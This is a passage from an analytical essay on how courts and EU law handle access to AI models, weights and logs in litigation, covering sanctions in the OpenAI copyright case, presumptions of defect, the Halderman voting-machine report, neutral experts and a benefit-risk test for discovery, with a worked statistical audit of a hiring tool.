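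The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, while still allowing the publishers to use them for limited purposes. They also want costs, and a finding, binding on the jury, that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. Barring OpenAI from using the sample would fit the alleged harm fairly well, but the requested finding goes much further. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the sample. At that rate, a million missing conversations would contain about one more, and at ten times that rate, about 12. To justify a finding of systematic copying, the publishers would need to rely on the billions of other deleted chats, the concealment they allege, or other kinds of copying.

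Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March and again in April, when she raised the possibility of fines or of treating some of Monaco's answers as admissions. The July motion was still pending on 4 September, when both sides asked for judgment without a trial. PPC Land reports that the publishers sought judgment on ChatGPT's outputs against Microsoft alone, because they thought the issue could not be decided against OpenAI until the court ruled on sanctions. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judgment motions were undecided on 2 November. In late November OpenAI's running account of the case still listed no ruling on sanctions. OpenAI would probably have announced a win, though perhaps not a loss, so the sanctions motion was most likely still undecided.

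### The European Union's presumption of defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, handles withheld evidence differently. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market or into service after that date. It counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Injured people don't have to prove that the company was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

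The rules on evidence work in stages:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the evidence includes a trade secret, the court can take measures to keep it confidential.
4. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
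5. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

Unlike an American adverse inference, this presumption doesn't require proof of intent. But it establishes only the defect, so the patient must still connect the dangerous dose to an injury. The directive has separate presumptions that can help with this, including one that applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

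The words "at its disposal" leave a gap because a vendor that deleted the weights before the patient complained can't disclose them, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. The rule about excessive difficulty may help the patient, and national courts may have their own remedies for destroyed evidence. If neither helps, a vendor that keeps good records could be worse off than one that routinely deletes them.

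The directive also lets individuals claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. A newspaper can't use it to sue over copying, nor can a job applicant whose only complaint is discrimination. Even the patient may have to argue that bad advice can make a product defective. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product under the old directive. A chatbot vendor will probably cite that case, but the comparison may fail because a chatbot generates its own advice, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's.

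### Who decides whether the secret stays secret

A presumption is fairer if someone neutral first examines the claim of secrecy. The Court of Justice required such an examination in a data protection case, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it invoked trade secrecy.

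The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information it claimed was protected to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. National law could not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret was involved.

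This ruling interprets the right under EU data protection law to information about automated decisions, so it does not directly govern a product liability claim over a chatbot. Its procedure would still suit such a claim, because a company can't withhold information simply by calling it secret, and the challenger doesn't automatically receive it. The procedure would be harder to apply to a chatbot in practice, because a judge can read a credit formula with an expert's help but can't learn much from a file of model weights unless someone runs the model.

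### Can a presumption replace access to the weights?

The case for relying on a presumption is that the patient wants the weights only to prove that the chatbot was unsafe, and the vendor is much better placed to find out whether it was. If the court will presume a defect when the vendor stays silent, the vendor must let an expert test the old model, produce its own records or accept the presumption. It will usually choose the option that harms it least, and the weights stay on its computers in all three cases.

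The trial judge in *Chubbs*, the California murder case, took a similar approach, barring the prosecution from using the DNA program's results unless it disclosed the program's code. An appeal court later overturned the order.

Vendors can reply that this punishes them for keeping a legitimate secret. Even the vendor of an excellent product would refuse to reveal weights worth billions, so a refusal is weak evidence of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. Challengers could also demand the weights in the hope of a refusal, and then win on a presumption without any evidence of a fault.

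This objection is convincing against a rule that presumes a defect whenever a vendor withholds its weights. It is much weaker against the directive, which requires a plausible claim first and limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. If supervised tests on a snapshot would answer the question, a court should not need to order the vendor to hand over a copy. A vendor that also refuses the tests is protecting more than its weights. Even then, it can rebut the presumption with other evidence.

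The presumption has a more serious drawback for people outside the case. A vendor facing one injured patient might prefer to accept the presumption and pay compensation, because the tests could reveal a fault that affects a million other users. Those users would then never learn of the fault.

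## Rules for court-ordered access to a model

Under coordinated disclosure, other users learn of a fault when the vendor fixes it or when the deadline passes. An ordinary lawsuit does not guarantee that they will, although several of its procedures resemble those security researchers use. Neither CERT/CC's guide nor the study by Cen and colleagues compares coordinated disclosure with litigation, so the pairings below are an interpretation and not established doctrine.

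| Coordinated disclosure | Closest equivalent in a lawsuit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Discovery request | The finder gives the vendor information; the challenger demands it from the vendor |
| Embargo | Protective order | An embargo normally ends with a fix or a deadline; a protective order lasts until a judge changes it |
| Coordinator | Neutral expert | A coordinator tries to reach everyone affected; a neutral expert answers questions in one case |
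| Publication deadline | Court schedule | The deadline makes the flaw public; the schedule only moves the case towards trial |
| Safe harbour | Order allowing tests despite the terms of service | The vendor chooses to offer safe harbour; the order binds the vendor but covers only the tests the judge allows |

American judges can already order tests of a model. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" an opponent's electronic information. A judge can therefore order a vendor to give an expert a test account. A vendor that then closed the account because the expert broke its usage policy would be disobeying the court.

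### A sealed report on voting machines

One American case, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, went through both procedures. Voters challenged the security of Georgia's voting equipment, and in September 2020 a federal court let their experts test one of the state's Dominion touchscreen machines under a protective order and continuous video monitoring. Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on the testing and found flaws in nearly every part an attacker could reach (Halderman 2023). The worst would let someone who had broken into a county's central election computer spread malicious software to every machine in the county. The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes.

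Halderman filed the report under seal on 1 July 2021. An independent researcher could have written to Dominion the same day, but the parties waited for the court, which told them in December to share the report with the company. *Notice* (2022), a court filing by CISA, the federal agency that coordinates the disclosure of flaws in election equipment, says Dominion received the unredacted version on 4 February 2022. That was 218 days after Halderman filed it, more than twice Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

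Louisiana used the same model for early voting and asked to see the report, offering to obey the protective order. Judge Amy Totenberg refused on 10 January 2022 because she feared that hackers might get hold of the details and that other states and organisations would make the same request (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, *Order*, 2022). She suggested that Louisiana could hire Halderman to examine its own equipment.

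Totenberg's fear of leaks was reasonable, but Louisiana, which had elections due that year, would have had to pay someone to rediscover flaws already described in the court's files. Under coordinated disclosure, the organisations running the affected machines are among the first a coordinator wants to reach. Totenberg moved closer to that approach on 2 February, when she let Halderman send the report to the agency so that it could alert other states.

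The parties then disagreed about when to publish the report. According to Federal News Network's *Feds oppose immediate release of voting machine report*, Georgia wanted a redacted version released immediately, arguing that secrecy undermined confidence in its elections, while the voters' lawyers proposed waiting 30 days. CISA asked the court to wait until the affected states had been able to install any fixes. It said that even a redacted report could help attackers, and that 30 days might be impractical because CISA did not control how quickly the vendor and the states would act.

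The agency confirmed nine flaws in a public advisory on 3 June 2022, four months after it received the report. Dominion's updated software won federal certification in March 2023, but the full report was still sealed in May. Freedom to Tinker's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) argued that the duty to disclose responsibly had passed from Halderman to the court because he had written the report under a protective order. The court released it in June with a few narrow redactions.

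The usual process was still incomplete. Halderman couldn't check whether the repairs worked because he had no access to the updated software, and Georgia announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election.

### Where the comparison fails

CERT/CC advises finders and vendors to presume good faith, but opponents in a lawsuit rarely do. When Dominion gave the sealed report to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, the voters complained that it had no permission to do so. Dominion replied that the protective order allowed it to consult expert witnesses (*Voters Say Dominion Gave Sealed Report to Nonprofit* (2022)). In ordinary coordinated disclosure, asking outside specialists for help with a reported flaw is part of a vendor's job.

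Compulsion also changes what people share. A finder who wants a flaw fixed will usually volunteer details the vendor did not ask for, but a vendor answering a discovery request has a strong incentive to read it narrowly, and the challenger may not know what to ask for. The vendor's lawyers may also worry that a quick repair will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces that worry because it generally stops a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the product was defective.

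The most serious difference is that a plaintiff can settle and sell the right to publish, which is the source of a finder's bargaining power. FindLaw's *A New York Times Reporter's First Amendment Civil Disobedience Claim* explains the economics using a suit over a drug. The manufacturer will pay extra to keep its documents secret, and the plaintiffs lose nothing by agreeing, so both sides gain while people outside the case are worse off. An AI vendor could likewise pay a patient more than the injury was worth to stay silent about a chatbot's dosing errors.

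Even a settlement that helps the public can prevent plaintiffs from fully examining a system. For almost two years, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud without a human taking part in the decisions. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. In 2017 Michigan settled one of the lawsuits after agreeing to suspend automated accusations and review past cases. Cen and colleagues point out that the settlement ended that suit before the plaintiffs got full access to the program. This left other users of similar software with less information about what had gone wrong.

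### Can an expert warn the public?

Like lawyers, experts who find a danger in protected material need permission to report it. If querying the public product can also reveal the danger, the expert could try to report it as an ordinary tester would, but the vendor would probably argue that the expert had learned where to look from its secret documents.

Ignoring a protective order is a bad option even for an expert with good motives. David Egilman was an expert for people suing Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He passed confidential company documents to James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who had issued subpoenas to help Egilman get around the order. *The New York Times* then published excerpts. The judge found that Egilman had "deliberately violated" the order and permanently barred both men from spreading the documents, but did not restrain any news organisation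 or website (FindLaw, *An Expert's Escapade, a Cautionary Tale*). An appeals court upheld the ban on Gottstein, which covered more than 500,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Lawyer Barred From Releasing Zyprexa Info*).

Egilman settled with Eli Lilly for $100,000, according to Drug Store News' *Eli Lilly settles with whistleblower for $100,000* (2007). Eli Lilly (2007) announced that he had admitted breaking the order and had acknowledged that his selective leaks gave an incomplete picture. He acknowledged this as part of a settlement, so it is weak evidence about what the documents showed. Selective leaking is still a danger, because the public can't compare the published pages with the unpublished ones.

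Halderman's route was lawful, but seven months passed before he could tell the agency. A judge could avoid most of that delay by writing an exception into the protective order at the start. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, recommends that every protective order and settlement in a vehicle safety case expressly allow the parties to give NHTSA safety information. Some commenters on its draft called this unnecessary because manufacturers already have to report defects and the regulator can demand documents. NHTSA replied that it can't demand information about a problem it has never heard of, and that manufacturers don't always report on time. It cited General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags as examples of why early warning matters.

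The regulator's recommendation is not binding, but some states have binding limits on secrecy. Florida forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard" and does not enforce private agreements that do so. Texas presumes that court records are open, including unfiled settlements and discovery documents that bear on public health or safety, and a party that wants secrecy must justify it.

For a chatbot, it is less obvious who should receive the warning. The protective order could name a regulator or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. After the vendor has had a few days to object, the order could let the expert report the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but not the vendor's code or training data. Vendors might fear that challengers would threaten to report a flaw to extract a settlement. That would be much less of a concern if the right to report belonged to the expert and the parties were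 forbidden to bargain it away.

### Neutral experts

A neutral expert could judge such a danger without a stake in who wins. JAMS, a private American company that runs arbitrations, allows only experts whom both sides accept to inspect an AI system (*Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause, Rules and Protective Order*, 2024). If the two sides can't agree, the arbitrator chooses, looking first at a list that JAMS keeps. The experts work in a secure environment set up by the party that owns the system and may not take any information out of it.

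The rule protects trade secrets well, and it would have avoided the fight over whether Ben Zhao could see the image generators' training data. It is less good for a challenger with little money, because the two sides share the experts' costs equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise. The rule also limits expert testimony on technical issues to what the arbitrator asks for, so a challenger may be unable to call a second expert to point out the neutral one's mistakes. Read literally, the ban on taking information out would also stop the expert from warning anyone about a danger.

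JAMS applies these rules only when the parties have agreed to them, though a vendor could put them in its terms of service. In court, Federal Rule of Evidence 706 already lets a judge appoint an expert. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests safeguards for auditors that would suit such appointments, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditing. But strict waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts.

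A sensible compromise would be for the neutral expert to operate the system while each side's expert proposes tests and sees the results. The neutral expert would then control access to the secrets, but the other experts could also interpret the results.

### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges deciding how much access to order. Suppose a woman meets the stated requirements for a job, but the employer's screening tool automatically rejects her. She suspects the tool favours men and sues the employer and the vendor.

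1. **Asymmetry.** The judge compares what each side has in seven categories: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Her request fails if she can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. **Justified access.** The judge works out the least access that would reproduce the elements of her claim, which serves as a baseline. Her request passes if it offers at least as much benefit for its risk as the baseline does.
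3. **Alternatives and safeguards.** The employer and vendor can offer something else, such as supervised testing. The substitute must be functionally equivalent for what she wants to prove and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

The comparison in the second step is:

B(requested) / R(requested) ≥ B(baseline) / R(baseline)

B is the benefit to the person requesting access, which the paper defines as what she would have to spend to recreate that access herself. R is the risk to the party holding the evidence, meaning the size and likelihood of a possible loss. A request for exactly the baseline always passes because the two sides of the comparison are equal.

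The paper suggests that the baseline for access in a hiring case like this one might be the ability to query the tool, information about how the employer uses it, and perhaps an anonymised sample of applications. Requests for the complete source code, the model's weights or all the personnel files would probably fail, according to the paper.

The test has no separate exception for trade secrets. Cen and colleagues argue that a vague exception could eliminate the right to access, and that the risk calculation and the third step already protect secrets. A vendor that considers every form of access too dangerous could accept an adverse inference instead. The test is an improvement on making a judge choose between one side's claim of relevance and the other's claim of secrecy.

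### Can one kind of access replace another?

The third step assumes that one kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power might make up for limited access to a model. If a vendor can no longer run an old model that may have copied a publisher's articles, it might let the publisher search the training data instead. This idea is useful because it lets the parties focus on the question the challenger needs to answer rather than on access to a particular secret.

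Some kinds of evidence are useful only in combination. Houston's school district used a secret program, EVAAS, to score teachers and decide which ones to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, an expert working under a protective order got far more access to the program's code than any teacher had, but could not reproduce the scores without the underlying data. Each score depended on data about other teachers and students, so correcting one score could change all the others.

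The judge in that case saw no need to order the company to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't check, the court should instead stop it from using the algorithm. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. This remedy works well against a school district that can evaluate teachers in other ways. It would do less for the rejected job applicant, who also wants compensation and has to prove what the tool did.

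### Problems with the ratio

A ratio can rank a small request with almost no risk above a larger one that the challenger needs. The scores below are invented for the hiring case.

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: test account, settings and a small sample of applications | 40 | 2 | 20 | Passes |
| One page listing the software versions | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | Passes |
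| Two years of scores and hiring decisions | 90 | 9 | 10 | Fails |

The list of versions does best, although it proves almost nothing. Even though the hiring records would more than double the benefit of the baseline at a fairly low risk, they fail. The problem gets worse when the baseline has almost no risk. If anyone could already query the tool online, the baseline's risk might be 0.1 and its ratio 400, so almost every further request would fail.

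Cen and colleagues also address the worry that challengers would ask for too much. They say that larger requests bring larger risks, and that a challenger can always fall back on the baseline. The fallback helps only if the baseline is enough to win. In their copyright example, the baseline lets a publisher get a chatbot to reproduce the publisher's articles, but the developer says the chatbot is merely predicting likely sentences. Cen and colleagues accept that the publisher may want more evidence to rebut this, and that evidence has to pass the ratio test. It would be better for the judge to ask whether the additional evidence is worth the additional risk.

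The judge also considers alternatives such as safeguards too late, only after a request has passed the second step. If an expert could study the two years of hiring records on a locked computer, with names removed, the risk might fall from 9 to 3 and the ratio would rise to 30. A well-advised challenger can have these safeguards counted at the second step by including them in the original request.

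Benefit and risk can be compared without a common unit, because the test is whether the benefit grows by at least as large a factor as the risk. A judge could measure one in dollars and the other in points. The main difficulty is measuring either one. The cost of recreating material is a poor guide to its value as evidence. No amount of money would let the applicant recreate an email in which an engineer warned that the tool rejected too many women, and a huge set of irrelevant files would be expensive to recreate.

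The risk figure comes mostly from the party that wants to withhold the evidence. In one of the MiDAS cases, the Michigan agency's cost estimate for producing claimants' records assumed printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages. Lawyers for other defendants said a single database query could export the same information. The judge did not decide whether this was true, but refused to let the agency use the most burdensome method as the standard. The paper's definition of risk also covers only risk to the party producing the evidence, so it could understate the privacy risk to the thousands of job applicants whose information is in the logs.

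The first step has a different problem, because it asks whether the challenger could prove her claim with evidence that nobody on her side has seen. Cen and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance how likely a claim is to be proved, and they give this as a reason for leaving that likelihood out of the benefit calculation, but the same uncertainty affects the first step. A strict judge could therefore recreate the circular demand for proof that they set out to remove.

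Their discussion of an older case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, suggests a solution. An employee suing for discrimination wanted emails stored on backup tapes that were costly to restore. The court used a sample to estimate how useful the emails would be before it ordered a large restoration, and it made the employee pay part of the cost. A judge in an AI case could likewise order a small test first. The judge would then need to ask only whether the evidence could settle a disputed point for either side, not whether it will favour the challenger.

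### What 4,000 test applications can prove

Suppose the judge gives the rejected applicant's expert a test account. The expert writes 4,000 realistic applications and puts men's names on a randomly chosen half and women's names on the rest. The tool passes 600 of the 2,000 applications from men (30%) and 460 of the 2,000 from women (23%), a gap of 7 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one such test to another, is:

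√(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 2,000) ≈ 0.014

The 7-point gap between men's and women's names has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the true gap is probably between 4.3 and 9.7 points. A gap five times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the expert assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain it either. The test is strong evidence that the tool, with the settings used, treats men's and women's names differently.

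The result is less decisive on some legal questions. US enforcement agencies have long treated a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the women's rate is 77% of the men's, but the margin of error runs from about 69% to 85%, so the true figure could be above or below the 80% threshold.

The test also can't show what happened to the woman who sued. The employer may have used an older version, set a higher pass mark or removed names before the tool read the applications. If it removed names, the expert should repeat the test with other clues to an applicant's sex, such as membership of a women's football team. To choose the right test, the expert needs the employer's settings from the week she applied. Such settings can vary a great deal. Cen and colleagues note that in the suit against Workday, the rules applied to Derek Mobley differed among the more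 than one hundred employers that rejected him.

Only the logs can show how real applicants fared. Suppose they cover 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool passed 28% of the men and 26% of the women. A tool biased against women could produce a gap of only 2 points if the women who applied were better qualified on average, so the expert would have to compare men and women with similar experience. The expert would also need to know how often recruiters overruled the tool. The employer could produce a sample that the other side can verify, as Midjourney agreed to do, instead of every application.

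The logs may lack the information needed to compare groups. CoreLogic, a company that screened prospective tenants for criminal records, recorded race only for applicants its program matched to a record, so nobody could use its data to compare the program's effect on all applicants of each race. A court can't order a company to produce information it never collected. An expert in the hiring case could guess applicants' sex from their first names, but wrong guesses would make the estimate less reliable.

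None of this requires a copy of the weights. If the vendor claims that it could not have reduced the bias without making the tool useless, the expert may need to retrain the model to check, but can do so under supervision on the vendor's machines. A copy would be justified only if supervised inspection had failed, for example because the vendor had tampered with the tests or could no longer run the model. The copy should then go to a neutral host, not to the applicant's lawyers.

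In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that cut their care budgets, and the state had to produce its training data and the weight it gave to each variable. If the hiring tool turned out to be as small and simple as that formula, refusing access to its weights under an ordinary protective order would be much harder to defend than it would be for a large model.

### From least to most intrusive

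These cases suggest a sequence in which a judge could grant access. This sequence is a proposal and not current law, but the judge who refused xAI's request for OpenAI's source code also expected a party to try less sensitive sources first.

1. The vendor preserves the model, settings and logs, and states under oath which version it used and whether anyone tested it for the alleged fault.
2. The challenger's expert queries the current product and a snapshot of the old version, with the court's permission to break the terms of service where the tests require it.
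3. The vendor produces the system instructions, the settings and its own test results on the disputed behaviour.
4. The vendor produces a small pilot sample of logs, then a larger one if the pilot shows that it would help.
5. An expert inspects or retrains the model under supervision, without taking a copy.
6. A neutral host receives a copy of the weights.

Before moving to a more intrusive step, the challenger would have to name a question that the previous steps had left open. If the vendor refused a step, the judge could presume the disputed fact against the vendor where the law allows this. The judge could also skip a step that plainly would not help. For example, someone who wants to prove that managers knew about a fault should go straight to the managers' messages.

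The vendor's best objection is that each completed step makes the next one look reasonable. A judge who has allowed 4,000 queries may find it hard to refuse a few logs, and then a few more. Requiring each step to address a question the previous one left unanswered limits this escalation. A vendor whose tool screens applicants for hundreds of employers could also face the same requests in hundreds of cases, with more risk of a leak each time. Courts could limit this repetition by letting later challengers use the results of earlier supervised tests, but a vendor that had settled the first case confidentially would resist.

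Challengers can object that granting access in steps gives a wealthy opponent many chances to delay. Two Black homeowners are suing State Farm, alleging that its software subjects Black customers' insurance claims to more scrutiny. The judge limited the first stage of discovery to identifying the software. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, but its witnesses could not explain how claims moved from one program to the next, and the plaintiffs still did not learn whether anyone had tested the software for racial bias. Cen and colleagues report that the company then used this thin record to argue that the case could not proceed as a class action. The judge rejected the argument in June 2025, more than two years after the suit began.

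Strict deadlines and running several steps at once would help. JAMS normally allows 75 days for gathering ordinary evidence and 105 for expert evidence, counted from the first planning meeting, though the arbitrator can extend both. Even with deadlines, paying experts to design and run the 4,000 test applications could cost more than the rejected applicant's claim is worth if she stands to win only a few months' wages.
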